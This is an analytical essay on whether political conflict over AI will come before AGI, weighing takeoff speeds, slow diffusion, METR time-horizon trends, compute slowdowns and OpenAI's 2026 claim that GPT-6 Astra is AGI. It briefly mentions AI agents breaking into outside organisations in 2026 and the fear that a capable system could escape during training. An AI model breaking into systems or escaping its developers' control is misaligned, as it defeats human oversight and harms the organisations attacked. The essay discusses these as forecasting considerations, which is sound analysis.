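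Early evidence favours Schubert. AI agents broke into outside organisations in 2026, and the break-ins were still leading to official inquiries and pauses in training weeks later. But the investigators and companies who responded follow AI as part of their jobs. Hobbhahn was writing about people who read the news, and they could easily have lost interest by then. We could conclude that the wider public remembered an incident only if it changed votes or brought people into campaigns.

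### How the claims have fared

The hidden-project claim describes poorly how AI developed. Chatbots reached a mass public in late 2022, and the most capable models now come from large companies that sell access to them and need data centres so large that a senator wants to halt their construction. Hanson was right that several projects would advance at once and learn from one another. He was less right about how machines would acquire knowledge. He had defended Cyc, a project to give a computer a large store of knowledge, whereas Yudkowsky expected an AI to absorb what it needed from the internet. Language models did learn from internet text, but they did so publicly and over several years.

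This verdict assumes a fairly strict definition of AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought that the language models of 2023 were already AGI. Most of the public reaction came after those models, so the two could say that AGI did arrive first, though in a popular product rather than a secret project. A secret project could still matter if a company's private models moved far enough ahead of the ones it sells.

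Yudkowsky's fire-alarm claim has held up better than he had reason to expect. He made an exception for a running AGI, which he thought everyone would recognise. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the AGI era had begun, and others denied it. The model may not be AGI, but if it is, then even a running AGI does not produce agreement.

The social part of his argument has held up less well. He expected fear of looking foolish to keep respectable people from acting until it was common knowledge that AGI was near, and he expected the heads of major AI groups to mock the idea of catastrophe almost to the end. But by 2023 prominent scientists were signing public warnings of extinction, even though they still disagreed about when AGI would arrive. This resembles the gradual process that Grace described. If Barnett is right that language models prompted the reaction, its timing was not a coincidence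 either.

Barnett correctly predicted that governments and the public would notice AI before it had transformed the economy, but so far he has been wrong to expect United States rules to become stricter as the models improved. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and by late 2026 the federal government was relying on a voluntary accord with the companies, although some states had passed their own laws. The forecast about deception rules could still come true, since its deadline is years away.

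Barnett was wrong to expect attention to lead fairly smoothly to regulation. Experts disagree about how near and how dangerous AGI is, so a government that wants to wait can always find experts who support waiting. Attention can also be shallow. Chueri and Törnberg found that members of parliament still rarely spoke about AI and work three years after the chatbots arrived. Barnett's argument also depends more on his second reason, that AI will improve over years, than on the other two. If the step from today's models to AGI took a few months, people who thought ahead and cared about their survival could still have no time to pass a law.

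Barnett was not forecasting conflict. If governments had tightened the rules as quickly as people became worried, there would have been less to fight about. Worried people have more reason to organise when they get no rules, and the companies that would have to obey the rules have a reason to organise against them.

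## Slow progress and the time that politics needs

De Garis and Barnett both relied on slow progress to give people time to act. But "slow" can mean that AGI is far off, that AI takes years to pass through the human range, or that people take decades to adopt it. Slow adoption makes conflict before AGI less likely, because people seldom fight over something that hasn't reached them.

### Three meanings of slow progress

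A distant timeline is a forecast that AGI will arrive many years from now. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 has a distant timeline even if they think it will then go from human level to far beyond in an afternoon.

In a slow takeoff, AI progress around and beyond human level takes a long time, whenever it begins. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days.

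Slow diffusion means that people and firms take a long time to adopt a technology after its invention. Even if a laboratory built AGI next year, most offices might still not use it in 2045.

Takeoff may even be faster if AGI arrives later. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that developers probably have less spare computing power now than they will have later. If someone finds a much better method today, there is little idle hardware to scale it up on at once, but in twenty years there might be a lot. People who hope AGI arrives later so that politics has more time could therefore get a takeoff that leaves very little time for a political response.

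If AGI is distant, there will be time for more elections and campaigns before it arrives, including campaigns against narrow systems. But few people will organise against a machine they don't expect for thirty years. We should therefore expect disputes over AI's present effects early and disputes over whether to build AGI late.

### Takeoff in economic doublings

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined slow takeoff in 2018 by its effect on the economy. According to AI Impacts, he proposed that takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output would similarly double over eight years before it doubled over two.

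At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is therefore very fast by ordinary standards, and Bostrom would call a four-year transition moderate.

Christiano's reason was that before anyone has an incredibly capable AI, someone will have a slightly worse one, and companies will already be making money from it. He concluded that AI will change the world earlier, relative to the arrival of the most powerful systems, in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* similarly argues that as long as someone finds a practical use for AI, systems short of superhuman ability will cause large economic and technological changes, and probably social ones.

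This predicts broad and intense conflict, because four years of 19% growth would change who has work and who has money, and would include two elections to the United States House of Representatives. But the conflict need not come before AGI, because Christiano's definition covers only the order of economic events. A company could build AGI, on a modest definition, before or during the four-year doubling. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, so by this measure takeoff has not begun. If OpenAI's claim about Astra, which Live Science examines in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, is right, then AGI has come before the takeoff and most of the conflict it would cause.

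The public might also get less than four years' warning. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else, and points out that the AI part can grow for a long time before it matters to the total. If the AI part starts at a thousandth of world output and doubles every year while the rest grows by 3%, world growth is still below 6% in the sixth year but reaches about 30% in the tenth. Anyone watching the growth figures would see little change for six years and then have perhaps three or four years to react.

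A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* suggests that the share prices of Google and similar companies could rise before economic output does, because investors bet on future profits. Large fortunes made from a technology that has yet to raise most people's incomes could start a political fight on their own.

Yudkowsky rejected Christiano's view in 2021. He expected the world economy to keep growing at its usual pace until an AI was powerful enough to overcome the obstacles that had held back weaker systems. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when trials and approvals take most of the time, and an AI that can drive a car still can't be used on the road without a regulator's permission. If he is right, the systems that come before AGI would give people little cause for political conflict.

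He also doubted that governments would respond well to an upheaval if one came first. He cited Covid-19, when rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. But the pandemic set off bitter disputes over lockdowns and vaccines within months. A government can respond badly to an upheaval while its citizens fight about it, so the example is weak evidence that conflict would come late.

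### Decades of diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will spread slowly. It distinguishes three stages, each with its own limits on speed: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the slower process by which people and organisations adopt those products.

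Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from switching to electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict whether individuals will do things such as commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex systems can fail in ways their developers miss. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed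 antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis.

Products can also have many users but little use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours involved it. That estimate is now old, and the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the claim that strict speed limits hold back its development. Still, trying a chatbot is different from reorganising a company around it, and it is reorganisation that would put large numbers of people out of work.

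If AI spreads slowly, conflict over it would be scattered. Translators would fight their regulator in one decade, and lawyers would fight theirs in another. Such groups could easily reach the level of organised dispute, but they would find it harder to combine into a bloc that changes an election, because they would not all be angry at the same time.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will have slow effects does not predict that political conflict over AI will come before AGI. They write that the argument holds even if the development of AI methods speeds up without limit. A company could then build AGI long before most people felt the effects of earlier systems. In Yudkowsky's argument, regulators who keep self-driving cars off the road delay the effects of AI, as slow adoption does in Narayanan and Kapoor's. He concludes that the world may look normal until it is too late, while they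 conclude that there is plenty of time.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when it is invented, so politics can still act after laboratories have developed it. This is reasonable for a tool that sits unused until an employer buys it, but it doesn't address the fear that a sufficiently capable system could escape during training. For people with that fear, it matters a great deal whether politics acts before or after such a system is developed.

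The answer also depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI has to perform every economically valuable task, Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to keep moving further away, because people will move to tasks that machines don't yet do, and those tasks will become the valuable ones. Under that definition, almost any political conflict over AI would come before AGI. If AGI is instead defined by a model's performance in laboratory tests, slow diffusion doesn't delay it.

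### The condition

For conflict that begins as a reaction to something AI has done, the order depends on three quantities. Conflict comes first if

**date an effect is widely felt + mobilisation lag < date of AGI**

The mobilisation lag is the time people take to organise politically about an effect after many of them feel it. Suppose many office workers lose their jobs to AI in 2027 and take three years to turn their grievance into a party platform. Political conflict would then begin in 2030. That would be before AGI if it arrives in 2032, but after AGI if it arrives in 2029.

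Political conflict over AI is more likely to precede AGI if AGI is far off, while slow diffusion of AI delays the conflict and makes AGI more likely to come first. A slow takeoff helps conflict come first only if AGI is defined strictly enough that slightly less capable systems begin to change people's lives before any system qualifies.

The lag also depends on the grade of conflict. Residents can petition a city council within weeks. Electoral conflict takes longer because it requires an election, and usually candidates who think the issue will win them votes. The condition may therefore hold for organised dispute but not for electoral conflict in the same country.

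This argument leaves out people who act before they feel any effects. De Garis's Terrans attack because of what they expect, and scientists signed warnings about extinction when nobody was dying. Because such people respond before the harm, conflict can precede AGI even if no earlier system has done much harm. But there are usually few of them at first, and Yudkowsky's point about ambiguous signs applies fully to them.

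### From an hour to a work-month

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the pace of progress using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR pays people to do a set of tasks and runs models on the same ones. It then fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time a task takes a person, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

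In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, at 60 minutes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) chose one month of work, or 167 hours, as a forecasting milestone, partly because a new employee starts to become useful after about that long. Going from one hour to 167 takes about 7.4 doublings (log₂ 167).

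How long this takes depends on which models one uses to measure the trend. METR found a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

| Doubling time | Time for 7.4 doublings | Work-month horizon, counting from February 2025 |
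|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 22 months | December 2026 |
| 4 months | about 30 months | August 2027 |
| 7 months | about 52 months | June 2029 |

About 47 months separate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 from the United States elections of November 2026. If people had widely felt some new effect of AI in February 2025, and it took 47 months to become an electoral issue, it would become one in January 2029. AI would reach the work-month horizon well before that date at the two faster rates, and about five months after it at the slowest.

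Even the slowest case depends on how the doubling time is rounded. METR describes 196 days as seven months, but it is closer to six and a half. At 196 days per doubling, the 7.4 doublings take a little under 48 months, so the electoral issue and the work-month model arrive within a few weeks of each other.

The 47 months are also a poor measure of the mobilisation lag. They begin with a product launch, when few people had yet felt any effect, and end on a scheduled election date. The true lag is shorter if AI became an electoral issue before November 2026, and longer if AI played no part in those elections. Counting the public's reaction from ChatGPT's launch also gives a more favourable answer, because November 2026 comes before every date in the table, though only by a month in the first row.

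Congressional elections, held every two years, give a simpler test. A period of 22 months can fall entirely between two elections, so the horizon could grow from an hour to a month before voters have any say. A period of 30 months always includes at least one election, and 52 months include at least two. One election may not be enough, because parties often need a defeat to learn that an issue matters.

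A work-month horizon is not AGI. Kwa and colleagues say they are forecasting software tasks, not general ability. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR adds that its tasks are self-contained and that a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people and success that is harder to define. METR also compares models with someone new to the work, such as a freelancer, rather than an experienced employee. A model that fails half the time at month-long programming tasks might be some way short of matching people across most cognitive work, or it might already exceed them at a lot of it.

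METR also calls readings above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. Sixteen hours is four doublings from one hour, so the other 3.4 doublings in the table are extrapolation. METR had only 31 tasks that it thought would take a person eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for five of them and estimated the rest. A mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 matters much less. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). That is about a third of a doubling, which adds roughly one month to the first row and two to the last.

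METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) states its conclusion in its title. Newsroom America reports two results that suggest AGI is further away than the horizons imply. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

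Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data on how employees of OpenAI and Google use AI. It finds that the tasks AI can complete in their work are messier and much shorter than those in the forecasts. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time in real work grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If real work is the better guide to when AGI will arrive, political conflict has more time to develop first than the table suggests.

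By contrast, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that another METR study found faster progress. The study estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. The estimate concerns general capability, so halving the times in the table would be a mistake. Anthropic also redacted some of the evidence. But the acceleration is clearest in models that the company had not released. This affects whether political conflict comes before AGI, because the public can't react to the effects of a model that only its developer uses.

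Naam and METR could both be right. Models may be improving quickly at research whose results a computer can check, while still struggling with ordinary office work. In that case, developers could get close to AGI before most workers had much reason to organise.

### Whether progress has to be slow

Political conflict over AI can come before AGI even when progress is fast, as long as people react quickly enough. If an effect of AI appears a year before AGI and people take six months to react to it, the conflict still begins six months before AGI.

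Fast progress can also make people feel the effects of AI sooner. Companies that expect AGI soon spend enormous sums on data centres and their power supplies. Residents see the construction and may pay for some of it through their electricity bills, so they can object before any model has changed their work. Suppose people feel the effects of this investment in 2026 and take two years to organise. Conflict would then start in 2028, before AGI if it arrives in 2029. If progress were slower, people might feel the first serious effects in 2035 and take five years to organise because nothing seems urgent. Conflict would then start in 2040, after AGI if it arrives in 2038.

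Slow progress gives people time to adapt, so they may have less to fight about. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI and telling it what to do. They compare this change with the Industrial Revolution, since most people did manual work before it. They also cite the sociologist Karen Levy's account of truck drivers, who inspect their vehicles, keep food cold, secure loads and often help to unload them. If software takes over motorway driving many years before it can do these other tasks, drivers may keep their jobs in a different form, and the older ones may simply retire.

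But a slow decline can also give grievances time to grow. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that copywriters and translators have already lost a lot of work. Workers whose trade shrinks over fifteen years have time to form associations, find sympathetic politicians and blame someone, which they may not have if it disappears in one year. Slow progress can therefore reduce or increase the number of people willing to fight, depending on whether they find other work as good as what they lost.

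The claim that political conflict will come before AGI requires AI to affect people visibly well before it becomes AGI, and it requires those people to organise quickly enough. De Garis's conclusion could therefore hold even if progress is fast.

### How conflict and rivalry change the date

Political conflict can change the date of AGI, but the condition is based on a fixed date. Opponents can block new data-centre capacity, legislatures can restrict the training of AI models, and laboratories can pause development under pressure.

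Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, provide a way to estimate the effect of having less computing power, or compute. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on the compute used to train it multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute. After an adjustment period, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total, then

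**growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of compute**

where *c* is a constant estimated from past data. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, and its doubling time becomes twice as long.

They applied this to OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. The slowdown delayed the work-month horizon from 2029 to 2033. For a model that succeeds 80% of the time instead of 50%, the delay was seven years. The same arithmetic would apply to a slowdown caused by protest, although protest is not the cause of the one OpenAI projects. With the four-month doubling time, if opponents had halved the growth of compute a year after February 2025, the work-month horizon would have taken about 47 months to reach instead of 30.

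But halving the growth rate would be extremely difficult. Blocking a few sites is more likely to reduce compute once and leave its later growth unchanged. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, which implies that both doubled about every seven months. At that rate, losing a tenth of its compute would set OpenAI back about one month, or less if it could build elsewhere.

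The model also assumes that compute, not researchers, limits progress. This rules out what forecasters call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues tested one prediction of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, a shared straight-line relation between compute and time horizon explained about 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks. They do not consider this result decisive. If AI systems doing AI research already produce much of Anthropic's progress, opposition to data centres would delay AGI by less than the model predicts.

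A temporary delay can also make the later stages faster. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* warns that a moratorium on large training runs would leave unused computing capacity that developers could use as soon as the moratorium ended. The public would have more time before AGI but might have less during takeoff, when, according to the essay, time is more valuable.

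Rivalry between countries can bring AGI forward. If a government fears that another country might build AGI first, it has a reason to pay for hardware and override local objections. In Whitfill's model, faster growth in compute means faster growth in AI ability. De Garis expected armies to exert this kind of competitive pressure.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about races. They point out that meatpacking, mining and steamboat companies once competed by neglecting safety, and that regulation ended such races by making companies bear the costs. Among self-driving car companies, the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. But all these companies answered to governments that could punish them, and rival states have no such authority above them. The essay also excludes military AI and mainly discusses races to deploy products, so it offers little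 reassurance about a race between states to build AGI.

An organised dispute over AI that happens before AGI will always have come first, but it can still affect whether electoral conflict also precedes AGI. Suppose that companies are on course to build AGI in the middle of 2028 and that AI will first decide votes that November. If local opposition delays AGI by a year, the election comes first. If politicians respond to the opposition by declaring a national race and paying for data centres with public money, AGI may arrive several months earlier than planned, and voters in November will be deciding what to do with it.

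## When general AI is expected, and the claim that it has arrived

The later AGI arrives, the more time there is for political conflict over AI to develop first. On 3 September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, said that AGI might just have arrived. Forecasts published by then ranged from 2028 to 2050. Differing definitions of AGI explain only part of this disagreement.

### What OpenAI claimed

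Brockman was speaking at a press briefing for the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) quotes him as saying of AGI's arrival, "I think it might be about this model". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he called it "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, and said that anyone who wanted to call Astra the first AGI could reasonably do so. He was most direct in TNW's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), where he left readers to decide for themselves, then added, "I think we're there."

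This was one executive's opinion. The company's launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the world's most intelligent but does not call it AGI. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, according to Siegler, who cites The New Stack. Three days later Kagi News (2026), a news aggregator, presented Brockman's personal view as the company's, reporting that OpenAI had said Astra crossed the AGI threshold.

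Under its earlier contract with OpenAI, Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and its share of OpenAI's revenue once independent experts confirmed that AGI had arrived, according to *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* in the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost. The two companies revised the agreement in April 2026, and OpenAI's payments now run until 2030 whatever progress it makes. Brockman could therefore talk about AGI in September without reopening his company's most important deal. He also had a reason to, since OpenAI had filed confidentially to go public.

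Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a later date. In August he said that the company was not quite at AGI but that by the end of the year it would have an internal system he would call AGI. Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) traces the estimate to an interview with *TIME*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI, a figure nobody outside the company can check. TMTPost reports that after the launch, Altman dismissed the declaration of AGI as an irrelevant marketing term.

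Brockman and Altman differed by only a few months, and Brockman did not think AGI had an exact arrival date. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that OpenAI's founders had expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI. Instead, he said, people have their own definitions and AGI is "almost this blurry thing". If he is right, whether Astra counts as the first AGI depends partly on the definition used.

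### Astra against OpenAI's own definition

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Reports of the launch gave two other definitions, both harder to test. Forlini says that OpenAI once required a system to do *all* economically valuable work at least as well as people, while TNW gives the definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. A model could be generally smarter than most people and still do much of their work badly, so it could meet one definition but not another.

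Astra is exceptionally good at some things. OpenAI reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced that figure to 240, and Astra helped reduce it to 186. The model can also operate ordinary software by looking at the screen, so it can attempt many office tasks that earlier models could not.

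Astra's results on work tasks are less impressive. In OpenAI's own table, it scores 41.4% on AutomationBench, 40.9% on internal data-science tasks and 50.0% on internal design tasks. The AutomationBench score is more than double that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the table gives no human scores for these tests, so it doesn't show whether Astra outperforms people, who might also fail more than half of the tasks. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares models' work directly with that of professionals in dozens of occupations, but the table has no GDPval result for Astra.

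Independent tests come closer to measuring what the definition requires. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that, in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored about 80 Elo points higher than Sol on long pieces of knowledge work but roughly 80 points lower on a benchmark weighted by economic value. An 80-point gap means the higher-rated model should win about 61% of comparisons, so judges would usually prefer Sol, the older model, on the economically weighted tasks. On the firm's overall index, Astra scored about the same as Sol and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anyone who calls Astra AGI for its broad ability therefore needs a reason not to call Fable 5.1 AGI too.

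Astra is also unreliable. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined to answer. This rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra, a large improvement but still a serious problem for anyone who leaves the model to work alone. OpenAI's internal benchmark gives a hallucination rate of only 4.2%, but that figure is hard to interpret. TNW reports that the figure in the launch post changed to 2% on the day of publication and later changed back, and that two Stanford researchers could not find the number of test questions in the model's documentation.

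People still set the research priorities at OpenAI as well, according to the company. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, described Astra as the "automated AI research intern" he had hoped to have by September. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks to become the main limit on progress.

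The interventions are stronger evidence that Astra falls short of the charter's definition than the need for people to set priorities. The charter requires autonomy as well as skill, and an employee who needs help with half of a day's successful assignments isn't highly autonomous. Few jobs involve setting research priorities, and the charter only requires *most* work. The charter also doesn't exclude physical work. If nursing, cooking and building count towards the total, Astra is further from the definition than you would think from its scores on office tasks.

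On this evidence, Astra does not meet the charter's definition, or at least nobody has shown that it does. Brockman's claim is easier to defend under the looser definition, "generally smarter than humans", which an impressive enough range of abilities might satisfy.

### Why ARC-AGI-3 has two scores

Many reports of Brockman's claim also mentioned Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the aim and the rules, and then plan a way to win. Other reports gave 62.7%. Both figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They differ because the tests used different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what the model remembers.

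ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. The model can carry its notes forward, but it loses the private reasoning behind its earlier moves. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning and condenses the record when it grows too long, a process called compaction.

In July, OpenAI had argued for these two settings, retained reasoning and compaction, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It found that under the official harness, Sol had to work out each game afresh after every move, and the oldest moves disappeared from the record once it passed 175,000 characters. With both settings enabled, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

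| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better using the adapter with reasoning turned off than using the Standard harness at maximum effort, so memory made more difference than extra reasoning.

ARC Prize publishes both scores because the Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. OpenAI has a reasonable case that the adapter is closer to ordinary use, since any developer can turn the features on and a person playing the games doesn't forget the plan after each move. But its launch post compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's Standard harness score of 62.7%, which is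 still a very large improvement.

Even the lower score may be better than an ordinary person's. ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, but the score also depends on how few actions a player uses. OpenAI, which has an interest in the result, estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%, but the testers may not have played the same games as Astra. ARC Prize reports that Astra, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

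ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, and co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove a system had this ability. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. TNW reports that an older model, Claude Opus 5, went from 30.2% to clearing every level when run in a harness built by Nvidia. If clearing the benchmark were enough for AGI, that combination would qualify too.

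### Other objections to the claim

Some researchers would reject the claim even if Astra's scores were higher. Joscha Bach, who helped popularise the idea of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet or use vast computing power to answer a simple question. He expects such a system to be much more compact than a person and to learn from far less. His standard concerns how a machine becomes capable, so a model could do every job in the economy and still not meet it.

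Goertzel, who disagreed with de Garis about whether artilects could arrive peacefully, has used Astra. He finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. His test is strict, since most people could not do everything Goertzel can. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models are unreliable on problems unlike those in their training. The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in September that he disputes the claim that Astra is AGI.

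Agüera y Arcas, by contrast, thinks the claim came years late. He separates how general a system is from how good it is, and he regards even the first, barely articulate language models as general. They learned to predict the next word, but doing this well requires so much knowledge of the world that users could then ask them for almost anything. He thinks many people now use "AGI" to mean a superhuman machine. Brockman and his critics disagree about how good a general system must be to count as AGI, while Agüera y Arcas requires only that it be general.

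### What the forecasts are forecasting

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two questions about when AGI will arrive. On 26 July 2026 its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and about 1,900 the second. The weaker system must pass a conversation test, score well on two written tests and learn an old video game. The stronger one must pass a harder conversation test, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car. The four-year gap is good evidence of how much definitions matter, because the two groups of forecasters are similar in size and probably overlap a lot. The model car may account for much of the gap, since assembling it requires robotics.

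The Forecasting Research Institute uses a more demanding definition, under which AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute reported a median forecast of 2050 from the experts it surveyed in April and May 2026. The median for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, was 2047.

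Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median probability given for that was 80%. Multiplying this by the 50% chance of AGI by 2050 under that assumption gives roughly a 40% chance overall (0.8 × 0.5), so without the assumption the experts' median date would be later than 2050. This estimate is approximate because the two medians may come from different people.

AI Impacts, which has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers, gives 2042 as the date when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, based on answers from December 2024. This definition is stricter than the institute's in one important way, since it includes physical tasks, yet the date is eight years earlier. Including physical tasks should make the date later, so the difference must come from who answered, how optimistic people felt at the time, or how the question was worded. Wording shifted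 the answer by decades in the survey that Yudkowsky cited.

The AI Futures Project forecasts a series of milestones, including an AI that could replace a developer's entire programming staff and, later, one that beats the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Separate milestones are useful because a forecaster can expect the first soon and the second much later. The project's April 2026 update assumed that METR's time horizons were doubling about every four months.

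All of these forecasts predate Astra. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Experts who expect AI to do worse in real jobs than on tests could still be right about 2050, but the benchmark results are a reason to think the institute's median forecast is too late.

### News from November and December

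By 19 November OpenAI had replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. Zvi, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, warned that AI capable of all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down, though he added that it might not. He reported that Christiano, who defined slow takeoff in terms of economic doublings, had warned about the same danger on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. If such an AI did arrive within a year, it would come close to meeting the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of general AI more than twenty years before its experts' median date.

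The same newsletter contains evidence that research judgement is improving more slowly than other abilities. Anthropic has a benchmark that tests whether models can tell which AI safety research ideas are worth pursuing. Zvi reports that once a shortcut is removed, scores have fallen over time, in some cases below chance. He suggests that the models may disagree about research with the people who wrote the benchmark, which would make the scores poor evidence of ability.

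A week later Zvi reported in his newsletter that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Lean makes a faulty step very unlikely, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the Riemann Hypothesis and that the proof contains no unjustified assumptions.

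If the proof stands, Goertzel's complaint that AI lacks a creative spark will be much harder to defend, although he made it about an earlier model and we would need to know how much Alpöge contributed to the proof. The proof would be weaker evidence on whether AGI has arrived under definitions that require a broad range of abilities. In the same issue, Zvi describes AIs as remarkably bad at writing, and many more people write for a living than prove theorems.

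Altman spoke at an Amazon conference on 1 December, a month before his own deadline. Business Standard (2026) reports that he expected progress to accelerate again in 2027 and said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. The report doesn't mention an announcement of the internal system he had promised to call AGI. Even if he announces one, outsiders won't be able to test it until OpenAI gives them access.

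### Three definitions and their dates

| Definition | What the system must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | Attempt an open-ended range of cognitive tasks, however unevenly | Already here: by 2023 for Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, or September 2026 for Brockman |
| Middling | Match a typical skilled adult across most cognitive work, with little supervision | About 2027 to 2032 |
| Demanding | Outperform strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, or people at every task | 2042 to 2050 on the survey medians, possibly much earlier |

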